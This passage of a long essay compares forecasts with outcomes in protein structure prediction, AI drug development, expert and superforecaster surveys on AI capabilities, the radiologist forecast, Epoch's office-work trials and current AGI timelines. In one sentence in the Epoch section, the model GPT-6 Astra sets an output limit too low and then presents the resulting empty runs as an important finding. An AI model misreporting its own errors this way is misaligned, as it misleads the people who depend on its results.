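The older methods still did at least as well as deep learning on RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds into shapes. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suspect the cause is a shortage of examples, since the Protein Data Bank released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. After that round, CASP's *Message Board* (2025) announced a public coding contest for RNA. CASP (2026) reports that the contest confirmed the earlier finding and that both kinds of method "fail badly" when no related structure is known.

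### Drug-like molecules

For drug design, the most important test is predicting how a small molecule binds to a protein. AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor to AlphaFold 2, can model both together. The organisers ran it as a comparison in the 2024 round, and it beat every group that entered. But only about half its predictions placed the molecule within 1 ångström of its measured position, a threshold that Kryshtafovych and colleagues consider a realistic standard for chemists. Drug companies had supplied these targets from work on well-studied proteins, so the test was easier than the search for a new kind of drug.

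Entrants did much worse at predicting how tightly the molecules bind. CASP scored them by Kendall's τ, which takes every pair of molecules and compares the predicted order with the true one:

τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

The score was only 0.42, which means that 71% of the pairs were in the right order, ignoring ties, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second stage the organisers gave out the measured structures, and the predictions did not improve, so knowing the exact shape was not enough to tell a strong drug from a weak one, at least with current methods.

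Outeiral describes an experiment that suggests why. Researchers took an enzyme that holds the molecule ATP in a pocket and replaced every residue lining the pocket with glycine, the smallest amino acid. This removed the side chains that hold ATP in place, but four leading programs, including AlphaFold 3, still put ATP in the pocket. They did the same when the researchers filled the pocket with bulky residues, even though this made atoms overlap. The programs had apparently learned ATP's usual position but not what keeps it there.

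Newer programs may do better. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company that Alphabet spun out of DeepMind, reported that its new system more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult set of proteins and small molecules. Outeiral accepts that the gains are real but calls the system "AlphaFold 3.5 in all but name" and notes that the company released few details.

AlQuraishi's forecast has therefore been most accurate where related sequences or structures guide the prediction, and least accurate where they are missing. If he meant only single protein chains, it was correct. By the end of 2022, he was telling reporters that "some of the next problems are going to be harder".

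### From "solved" to "stalled"

Four years after AlphaFold 2, Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that progress seemed "to have stalled", but they expected further progress soon from additional data, better algorithms and combinations of deep learning with physics. Outeiral is more pessimistic, and forecasts that companies will keep their methods secret and that the field will make less progress per pound than ever before. Neither gave a threshold for their forecast, so it will be hard to say later who was right.

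The 2026 round has not settled the matter. Mao and Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua on 30 November that a team from Nankai University and Tianjin's supercomputing centre had come first in several categories, including single chains, complexes and immune complexes. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the best of their models, so this success also looks like engineering. But the rankings do not show how accurate the winning models were, since a group can come first on antibodies and still get most of them wrong.

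General AI systems face a similar limit. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested how well AI coding agents could predict structures from sequences. The agents did reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they could not.

OpenBind, one of the hoped-for sources of data, is a British project that aims to measure 500,000 structures of proteins bound to small molecules within five years of its announcement in June 2025. Outeiral gives its planned rate as about 2,000 a week, at which 500,000 structures would take 250 weeks, or nearly the whole five years. Colbert (2026), in *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery*, reports that OpenBind released 717 structures in August 2026. At the planned rate, it would add only about 400,000 more by mid-2030. It will therefore be late unless it already holds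 a large unreleased stock or exceeds that rate.

Protein design has advanced since AlphaFold 2, however, so "stalled" is too strong a word for it. Before AlphaFold 2, a laboratory had to make a designed protein to learn whether it folded as intended. Researchers can now screen designs by computer first, and Outeiral estimates that this raised the success rate about tenfold within months. Antibody design was unsuccessful in 2023, but two years later four companies reported that between roughly 5% and 15% of their designs worked. Designers can choose shapes that the programs handle well, whereas researchers predicting structures have to work with the proteins found in nature.

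### Forecasts with probabilities attached

In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether an Alphabet company, such as DeepMind, would win the general category at the 2022 round of CASP. The 127 forecasters gave this a 90% chance, and the question resolved No.

DeepMind had not entered. The Decoder reported that the most successful teams had built AlphaFold into their own systems, which they could do because DeepMind had published the code. The crowd was right about the technology and wrong about the company. An Alphabet win required two things:

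P(win) = P(DeepMind enters) × P(win if it enters)

For Alphabet to have a 90% chance of winning, it needed at least a 90% chance of taking part and at least a 90% chance of winning if it did. An essayist for Metaculus considered these two probabilities separately. He gave Alphabet an even chance of taking part, because it had already gained the publicity and its next demonstration might be in drug design, and he thought it would probably win if it entered. His overall forecast was 40%, which implies an 80% chance of winning after entering.

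A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The crowd scored 0.9² = 0.81 and the essayist 0.4² = 0.16, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. One question can't show that forecasters in general had become overconfident, but this was the kind of mistake to expect after a surprise. People had taken into account how good AlphaFold 2 was but given too little thought to whether its makers still had a reason to compete.

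The same essayist was less accurate in forecasting how many structures laboratories would deposit in the Protein Data Bank in 2025. They deposited 2,938 in 2000 and 15,436 in 2020. He calculated that a straight-line trend would give 17,112 in 2025, but he expected faster growth, partly because of better electron microscopes, and forecast 24,030 from an exponential curve. His curve implies about 100,000 deposits from 2021 to 2025, and the straight line implies about 82,000. The archive grew by only about 70,000 structures, from about 170,000 in 2020 to roughly 240,000 in the summer of 2026. This is not an exact count of deposits, because laboratories can keep a deposit private for a time, but it is much closer to the straight line's total.

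Forecasters also had a chance to predict the scientific reward. Metaculus' *Will the creators of any iteration of AlphaFold win a Nobel Prize* set a deadline of 2030, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the chemistry prize in 2024. The 99% on display is only the last figure, and the crowd's "baseline score" of 11.2 is more informative. On that scale a constant forecast of 50% earns 0 and complete certainty earns 100, and

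100 × (1 + log₂ 0.54) ≈ 11

so a steady forecast of 54% would have earned about the same. The real average was higher if the site counted the unused years before 2030 as zeros. Either way, the 45 forecasters do not seem to have treated the prize as a foregone conclusion.

### AlphaFold 2's effect on research

Biologists took up AlphaFold 2 quickly, but that doesn't show that it changed what they discovered. *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) measured AlphaFold 2's effect on laboratory work by linking 530,495 proteins to the experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank. Fewer than 5% of these proteins had an experimental structure before AlphaFold 2.

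AlphaFold 2 is confident about some proteins and unsure of others. For each protein, Mohnen and Gans calculated its coverage, the share of residues that AlphaFold 2 predicts with high confidence. They then compared how deposits changed after the release for proteins with high and low coverage. In simplified form, their model is

deposits = protein's usual level + year's general level + β × coverage × (1 after the release, 0 before)

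The first term removes lasting differences between proteins, and the second removes changes that affect all proteins in a given year. β is then the extra change for covered proteins.

For a fully covered protein, the rate of new experimental structures rose by 41%, and the rate of follow-up structures for proteins already in the archive rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase. The proteins that researchers solved for the first time tended to be more closely related to proteins with known structures.

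Researchers also produced more structures of proteins in alternative shapes or bound to other molecules, which AlphaFold 2 can't predict well, and fewer structures from new protein families or with new folds. A predicted shape makes some experiments unnecessary and others easier, because a laboratory can use it to interpret its data and go straight to a harder problem. Mohnen and Gans worry that future AI systems will therefore have more data to learn from, but less varied data.

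The main weakness of the design is that coverage is not random. AlphaFold 2's confidence scores are highest for proteins with many relatives and solved templates, and interest in these might have grown anyway. Mohnen and Gans allowed proteins with different histories to follow different trends after the release, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The comparison also can't measure the total effect on the field. If a laboratory dropped a poorly covered protein to work on a well-covered one, the gap between the two would widen without any increase in total output.

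### When would AI-designed drugs reach patients?

Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to use this kind of prediction to develop medicines. In January 2025 he said the company would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of the year. That July, Fortune (2025) described the company's plan to design its own drugs for cancer and immune disease and license them out after early trials.

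The deadline passed without a trial. In January 2026 Hassabis moved the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). Mugglehead reported that the company's president, Max Jaderberg, told a London audience in April that human studies were close but gave no firm date. In May Hassabis told Bloomberg that he "misspoke" in 2025 and had meant pre-clinical trials, which take place before any human receives the drug. Quartz (2026) noted that these had begun.

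On 17 November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion in new funding and described its results as "setting the stage for clinical entry". Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, reported that this round and the company's $2.1 billion round in May were the two largest biotechnology investments that year.

The original forecast gave the company a little over 11 months, and nearly 22 had passed by the November announcement, so the timing ratio is at least 1.9. A forecast should be judged by the words people heard at the time, and Hassabis offered the reading under which this one came true only after the deadline had passed. The ratio exaggerates the miss, because a delay of about a year is ordinary in drug development. The forecaster was also raising money, as the leaders of the genome project had been.

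Other companies are further along. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) reports that as of October 2026 American regulators had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, and regulators are due to decide on it in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI drug is disputed, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation. Approval would be good news for computer-aided drug design but weak evidence about AlphaFold.

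Early results for AI-designed drugs are mixed. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that they have tended to do better than other drugs in phase I, but that the advantage may not last. A drug for the nerve disease ALS, which Verge Genomics had identified with AI, did not get beyond an early trial. Insilico Medicine had a more encouraging result in 2025 with rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company used AI to choose the target and design the molecule. In a 12-week trial of 71 patients, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. Each group had only about 18 patients, so a larger trial could easily give a different result.

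Better results in phase I would not change the overall odds much. According to rough figures in AIAIAI.FYI's tracker, 70% of drugs pass phase I, 33% of those pass phase II, and 25–30% of those pass phase III, so about 6% pass all three. If AI raised the phase I rate to 90%, about 8% would pass all three. There is more to gain in phase II, but a program doesn't help there if it designs a perfect molecule for the wrong target.

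### The end of disease

In April 2025 an interviewer for the American television programme *60 Minutes* asked Hassabis about the end of disease. He said it was within reach, "maybe within the next decade or so", and that he didn't see why not. He argued that designing a drug takes about ten years and billions of dollars, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had made a more detailed forecast in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The forecast depends on developers first building what he called powerful AI, a system more capable than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies that can direct experiments as well as analyse data. He thought this could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In the five to ten years after that, he expected biology and medicine to make the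 progress that humans alone would have made in 50 to 100 years. The results he listed included preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminating most cancer, preventing Alzheimer's disease and doubling the human lifespan.

Amodei argued that a small number of broadly useful discoveries, such as CRISPR and cheap sequencing, drive much of the progress in biology. He thought scientists could often have made them years earlier, so more talent should produce them faster. He accepted that cells, animals and patients respond at their own pace. But he thought trials take so long largely because most drugs barely work, and researchers need many patients to detect a weak effect. He argued that a drug with a strong effect can win approval quickly, and gave the example of the COVID-19 vaccines, which took about nine months.

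The averages that Minikel and colleagues cite, 13 years from a genetic finding to the first trial and 8 more to approval, give a way to test this. If AI made the first part ten times as fast and left the second alone, the wait would be

13/10 + 8 = 9.3 years

instead of 21, which is a little over twice as fast. To make the whole path ten times as fast, developers would have to complete the trials and the review in under ten months. The COVID-19 vaccines show that this is possible, but in a pandemic enough volunteers catch the disease within weeks. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's has to wait for healthy people to fall ill, however well the drug works. Researchers could save time by finding an early sign in the blood that reliably predicts the disease, but they would first have to show that it does.

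Amodei's forecast depends on much shorter trials as well as faster discovery, because a delay of 9.3 years would use up nearly all of the five to ten years it covers. He could reply that he is forecasting the rate of progress, not the wait for any one drug. Thousands of treatments could go through trials at the same time, and after an initial delay patients would get many more of them each year. That would be a good answer if the forecast covered thirty years.

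Hassabis's forecast has the same problem and an earlier deadline. Drugs usually take six to eight years to get from first trial to approval, so one that enters trials in 2027 would reach patients between 2033 and 2035. Even if every Isomorphic Labs drug succeeded, most diseases could still be untreated by then.

Neither of the large forecasts can be scored yet. Hassabis's falls due around 2035, and a scorer would have to decide how much disease could remain. Amodei's has no fixed date because it depends on when powerful AI arrives, and he described powerful AI without naming a test for its arrival. Even if it arrived in 2026, the forecast would fall due between 2031 and 2036. The doubled lifespan he forecast could not be confirmed by then, because people would not yet have lived that long. Hassabis's revised forecast for Isomorphic Labs's first human trial is much easier to check and falls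 due on 31 December 2026.

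## Whether AI forecasts have erred the same way

If AI forecasters have erred as Collins did about the genome, the capabilities they forecast should have arrived earlier than predicted, and the impacts later. The target dates of many AI forecasts have now passed, and some of those forecasts came from people who had no product to promote and who gave probabilities.

### The tournament of 2022

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked on the questions in teams for four months, with rewards for accuracy and for persuasive reasoning. They stopped updating their answers on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

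By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities the two groups had assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (school competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
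| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all of them would happen:

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

But rapid improvement in language models lay behind all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. If they were bound to occur together, the joint chance could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four figures.

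The median superforecaster expected AI to win an Olympiad gold in 2035, and the median AI expert expected it in 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so the timing ratios are about 0.23 and 0.38. The experts were closer, but there were few of them, and only nine AI specialists answered the tournament's question about when advanced AI would arrive.

Earlier forecasts for MATH were also too low. In August 2021, professional forecasters recruited by Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expected the best score to be 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, almost the level they had forecast for 2025. More recently, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that an expert panel's forecasts for a hard programming test had been too low.

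The tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air to capture at least 0.32 million tonnes that year, but the machines captured 0.01 million. The hydrogen forecast was about a price, as was Collins's forecast of the $1,000 genome, but it erred in the opposite direction. Companies have to build large plants to make hydrogen cheaper, whereas a better AI program can be copied as soon as it exists.

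### Three surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace, who studies AI forecasting, asked 352 AI researchers when machines would have an even chance of doing each of 32 tasks. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the answers in early 2023 and found no consistent bias. By his count, six tasks came earlier than the experts had predicted and six came later. The experts had correctly predicted 2023 for writing high school history essays.

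His dates give timing ratios for the 11 tasks that AI had achieved by then. The median ratio is 0.6 for those tasks alone, which would suggest pessimism, but about 1.1 when five overdue tasks are included, among them folding laundry and beating the best human players of Angry Birds. The higher figure is still biased towards early arrivals, because a task that the experts expected in 2026 could be counted in 2023 only if AI had achieved it early.

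Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and the experts did much worse. AI achieved nine tasks earlier than they forecast and none later. It had already achieved some of these before the survey. For example, a program beat champion poker players in 2019, but the experts expected this in 2027. They may have assumed that the survey would only ask about things not yet done. That wouldn't explain their errors on the five tasks that ChatGPT was the first to achieve, about three months after the survey closed. The experts had expected these to take between four and ten years, so the timing ratios are between 0.03 and 0.06.

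Alexander suspects that people give a number of years that sounds right, such as six for a task that seems hard but not impossible, whatever year they are asked. If so, the 2016 panel was lucky that the hard-sounding tasks were about six years away. The evidence is mixed. Between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later, half the shift expected if people always gave the same number of years. The experts were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would master the tasks, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the predicted and actual orders.

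The long-range answers from 2016 raised no concern when Alexander graded them, because the dates they predicted were still decades away. Two of those dates have since turned out to be far too late.

| Task | Achieved | Forecast in 2016 (ratio) | Forecast in 2022 (ratio) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the top entrants in the Putnam, a university mathematics contest | 2025 | 2051 (0.26) | 2027 (0.6) |
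| Prove new theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2026 | 2066 (0.2) | 2037 (0.27) |

The date for the Putnam is that of a result from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, compared with 90 for the best human. The date for new theorems is May 2026, when OpenAI disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. Grace's full wording was stricter, since it required a system to prove such theorems routinely and also to choose them. A judge who insisted that the system choose the theorems could still say the task has not been achieved.

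The 2022 experts were therefore worse than their predecessors on language and better on mathematics. Neither panel was simply the more pessimistic one.

Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, after ChatGPT changed many people's expectations. The researchers gave AI an even chance of building a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028. Coding agents could arguably do this in 2025, which would make the ratio about 0.4. The date depends, however, on how much human help a judge allows.

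### Famous mathematics problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved only one before 2026. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that AI then helped solve two more within three months. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's AI model, Claude.

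The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero. Those points help mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that the proof had passed several checking programs.

A year earlier, experts had estimated the probability of such an event. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) presents 277 experts' answers from August and September 2025 to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute. One question was whether AI would solve a Millennium problem or substantially assist in solving one. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that the median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter put it above 81% and another quarter below 30%.

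A probability for 2040 isn't a forecast date, but it can be turned into one with an assumption. Suppose the chance was the same each year. A 40% chance of reaching 2040 without a solution means that

(1 − yearly chance)¹⁵ = 0.4

so the yearly chance was about 6%, and the even-odds date was about 11 years away, in early 2037. OpenAI's solution came after one year, for a timing ratio of about 0.09. If the experts thought AI would improve over time, their even-odds date was later and the ratio is closer to 0.07.

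The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Williams reports that superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026. One was solved, so their Brier score was 0.9² = 0.81, the same as that of the crowd that expected an Alphabet company to win CASP in 2022. That earlier crowd had erred in the opposite direction, by expecting too much.

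One crowd of 182 forecasters did well on Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, giving a 58% chance, for a Brier score of 0.18. They didn't have to predict who would solve it. A separate Metaculus question by isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, stood at 38%, so its forecasters thought a human solution was more likely.

That was a reasonable view, because mathematicians were also making progress without AI. Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, colleagues of Alessandro Maria Masullo released a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had written without AI assistance. Mathematicians are still checking it. If the proof is correct, people who expected the hypothesis to stay open for decades were wrong about human mathematics as well as about AI.

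Some of the other questions remain open because of their wording. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) counts only a system that works alone and whose proof appears in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast from its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Alpöge worked with Claude and released computer code, so his proof doesn't settle that question.

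Traders on another market were betting on when the institute would next award a prize. Octagon AI, a company that analyses such markets, recorded the price of "before 2028" falling from 40% to 16% in February 2026. The institute's rules require a two-year wait after publication, so a solution published in September 2026 could not win before September 2028. The traders who sold may therefore be right even though mathematicians have two new solutions.

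### Capability forecasts that were too hopeful

AI's founders expected much faster progress than they got. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which gives a timing ratio of 3.9. The theorem is harder to date because it depends on which results count as important. A program settled a sixty-year-old question in algebra in 1996, which gives a ratio of 3.8, but the ratio is 6.8 if only the results of 2026 are important enough.

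In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The ratio for that forecast is already at least 3.0. Alan Turing made a more careful forecast in 1950, that in about fifty years at least 30% of questioners would mistake a computer for a human after five minutes' conversation. A chatbot posing as a 13-year-old boy fooled a third of its judges in 2014, and researchers in San Diego reported in 2024 that GPT-4 had fooled just over half. Turing's ratio is 1.3 or 1.5, depending on which test counts.

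People remember these quotations partly because they were wrong. In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala checked more broadly, going through 257 statements about the future of AI and finding 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. Over a third of the dates were 15 to 25 years after the statement, regardless of the decade in which it was made. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and the dates that had already passed looked much like those still to come. A forecaster who said "in 20 years" in 1970 has a ratio of at least 2.8.

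Recent forecasts of AI progress have also been too fast. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks prominent claims about AI, had settled five by September 2026 and found only one correct, the forecast that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast that an AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's forecast in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Amodei later defended his forecast as true of Anthropic and some of its customers, though he hadn't originally said whose code he meant.

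The website collects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about ordinary forecasters. But three of the four misses came from people who run AI companies and were raising money. The anonymous researchers and superforecasters of 2022 had less reason to stir up excitement, and they erred in the opposite direction. Murphy and colleagues found a similar gap in 2025, when most of their panel rejected the short timelines of AI company leaders.

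Money doesn't explain every forecast of overly fast progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, warned of rapid progress. Early in 2026, two of its writers found that measurable progress during 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace they had described. At that pace, each step takes about 1.5 times as long as they forecast.

Other forecasts for 2025 were close. More than 400 people answered a survey that AI Digest opened around the start of that year. Their median forecasts for the best scores on several benchmarks were near the actual results, though a little high on some. Asking about one year instead of ten and showing people the latest scores probably helped. But one-year forecasts can still miss a change of pace. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174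 on an index that combines many benchmarks. That was higher than the trend among earlier models implied.

### The radiologists

The best-known failed forecast about AI's effect on work was about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

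Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Radiologists' average income was about $520,000, up 48% since 2015. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, told the *New York Times* in 2025 that its radiology staff had grown by 55% since Hinton's remark. A 2016 forecast that hospitals would stop needing radiologists within five years has a ratio of at least 2.0.

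The software did improve. In 2017 a Stanford team reported that its program detected pneumonia on chest X-rays better than the average of four radiologists. By 2025 American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. In a Swedish trial of over 80,000 women, doctors who used AI to help read breast scans did 44% fewer readings and found at least as many cancers. Yet a 2024 survey found that only about half of European radiologists used AI at work.

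Some of the reasons for the delay also slowed genetic medicine, such as regulation and disputes over who pays. Another is that reading scans is only part of the job. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent 36% of their time on it. If AI did all the reading and everything else stayed the same, each radiologist could handle

1 / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 1.6

times as many cases. Hospitals would need fewer radiologists only if the number of scans grew by less than that, and cheaper, faster readings encourage doctors to order more.

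Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction. Read that way, his forecast was about a capability, and for some kinds of scan it came true early or on time. But his advice about training radiologists made sense only if the software would replace them, so it is fairer to score his prediction as an impact forecast.

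### Test scores and ordinary work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has measured the same gap on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a trial in which six models attempted 11 of the staff's normal tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Colleagues graded the results by the standard they use for each other's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Staff could safely hand over a task only if a model met 100% of its requirements.

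In one research task, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) describes a further test of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's benchmark index. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. The top two had almost the same index score, but Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on the office work and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%.

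A rough calculation shows why useful automation can lag far behind average scores. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one. It will meet all ten only 0.82¹⁰, or about 14%, of the time. If the chance is 95%, it will meet all ten about 60% of the time. In practice errors cluster, so more tasks would pass, but the pattern is the same. Scores rise for a long time with little effect on who does the work, and then a small further gain shifts many tasks to the model at once. Hong and colleagues had already dropped basic chart-making from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates it.

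Epoch is a small organisation that does unusual work, and it chose the tasks itself. A model that falls short of Epoch's standard may be good enough for an employer who wants a cheap first draft.

### Forecasts of adoption

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel has made more systematic impact forecasts, but the main ones can't be scored until 2030. The median expert expects AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by then, up from about 4% in late 2024, and driverless cars to provide 20% of ride-hailing trips. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, one participant compares AI's abilities to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He expects driverless cars to spread slowly because companies have to work through cities and their rules one at a time.

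Software that needs no permit has spread faster. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled. The panel's 18% refers to working hours rather than frequency of use, so this doesn't show that the panel's figure is too low.

One scored forecast reverses the pattern from biology. AI Digest's respondents were close on benchmarks for 2025 but underestimated the combined annualised revenue of the leading AI companies, which reached about $30 billion by the end of the year, nearly twice their median forecast. Revenue is an early kind of impact, since it shows that people are paying for AI but not that AI has made them more productive. A company can sell a chatbot to millions of people without a clinical trial, and nobody has to retrain for years to use it.

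The table sorts the main cases by how well they fit the pattern of early capabilities and late impacts.

| Forecast | Kind | Timing ratio or result | Fits the pattern? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold (tournament, 2022) | Capability | 0.23–0.38 | Yes |
| Tasks first achieved by ChatGPT (researchers, 2022) | Capability | 0.03–0.06 | Yes |
| AI helps solve a Millennium problem (expert panel, 2025) | Capability | 0.07–0.09 | Yes |
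| Hospitals stop needing radiologists (Hinton, 2016) | Impact | At least 2.0 | Yes |
| Computer chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1958) | Capability | 3.9 | No, late |
| Tasks achieved or overdue by early 2023 (researchers, 2016) | Capability | Median about 1.1 | No, roughly on time |
| Measurable progress in 2025 (*AI 2027*) | Capability | About 1.5 | No, late |
| AI companies' revenue in 2025 (AI Digest) | Impact | Nearly twice the forecast | No, higher than forecast |
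| AI outperforms radiologists (Hinton, 2016) | Capability | Early for some scans, unmet for the whole job | Depends on "outperforms" |
| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei, 2025) | Capability or impact | Met at some companies, missed overall | Depends on whose code |
| AI solves a Millennium problem independently (Metaculus, 2024) | Capability | Still open | Depends on "independently" and journal publication |

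## How far this record should move an AI timeline forecast

In late 2026, forecasts of when AI will match human professionals range from the next year or two to the second half of the century. In biology, Collins's thirty-year forecast for the $1,000 genome and AlQuraishi's ten-year expectation for protein structure were both far too long. If AI forecasters make the same error, their dates should move earlier, but two cases from other fields are limited evidence that they do.

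### Three current forecasts

About 1,900 people on Metaculus have forecast when someone will announce the first general AI system. In the second half of 2026, their median forecast was November 2030, and the displayed range was March 2028 to October 2036. To count, a single system must hold a long conversation with judges who are trying to identify it as an AI, assemble a model car, and do well on exam questions and programming problems. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review from a careers charity, criticises this definition as too strict because robotics lags behind, so a system might do most remote jobs well but fail to build the car. The review also considers the definition too lax, since a system might pass every test and still be unable to work alone for long or have a new scientific idea.

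The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel used a more demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercial AI system that can outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming it arrives by then, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

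Those dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century, which the experts give an 80% chance, so the year by which they give it an even chance overall is later than 2050. An overall chance of 50% is a conditional chance of 62.5% (50% divided by 80%), which is midway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065. The even-odds year is therefore roughly 2057.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts narrower milestones. One is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave each author's forecast for this milestone, assuming that companies go as fast as they technically can.

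| Forecast | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| General AI system (Metaculus, second half of 2026) | November 2030 | March 2028 – October 2036 |
| AGI, if it arrives before 2100 (expert panel, spring 2026) | 2050 | 2039–2065 (middle half) |
| Automated Coder (Kokotajlo, August 2026) | November 2027 | January 2027 – April 2030 (middle 80%) |
| Automated Coder (Halstead, August 2026) | January 2029 | January 2027 – January 2050 (middle 80%) |
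| Automated Coder (Lifland, August 2026) | January 2030 | June 2027 – October 2070 (middle 80%) |

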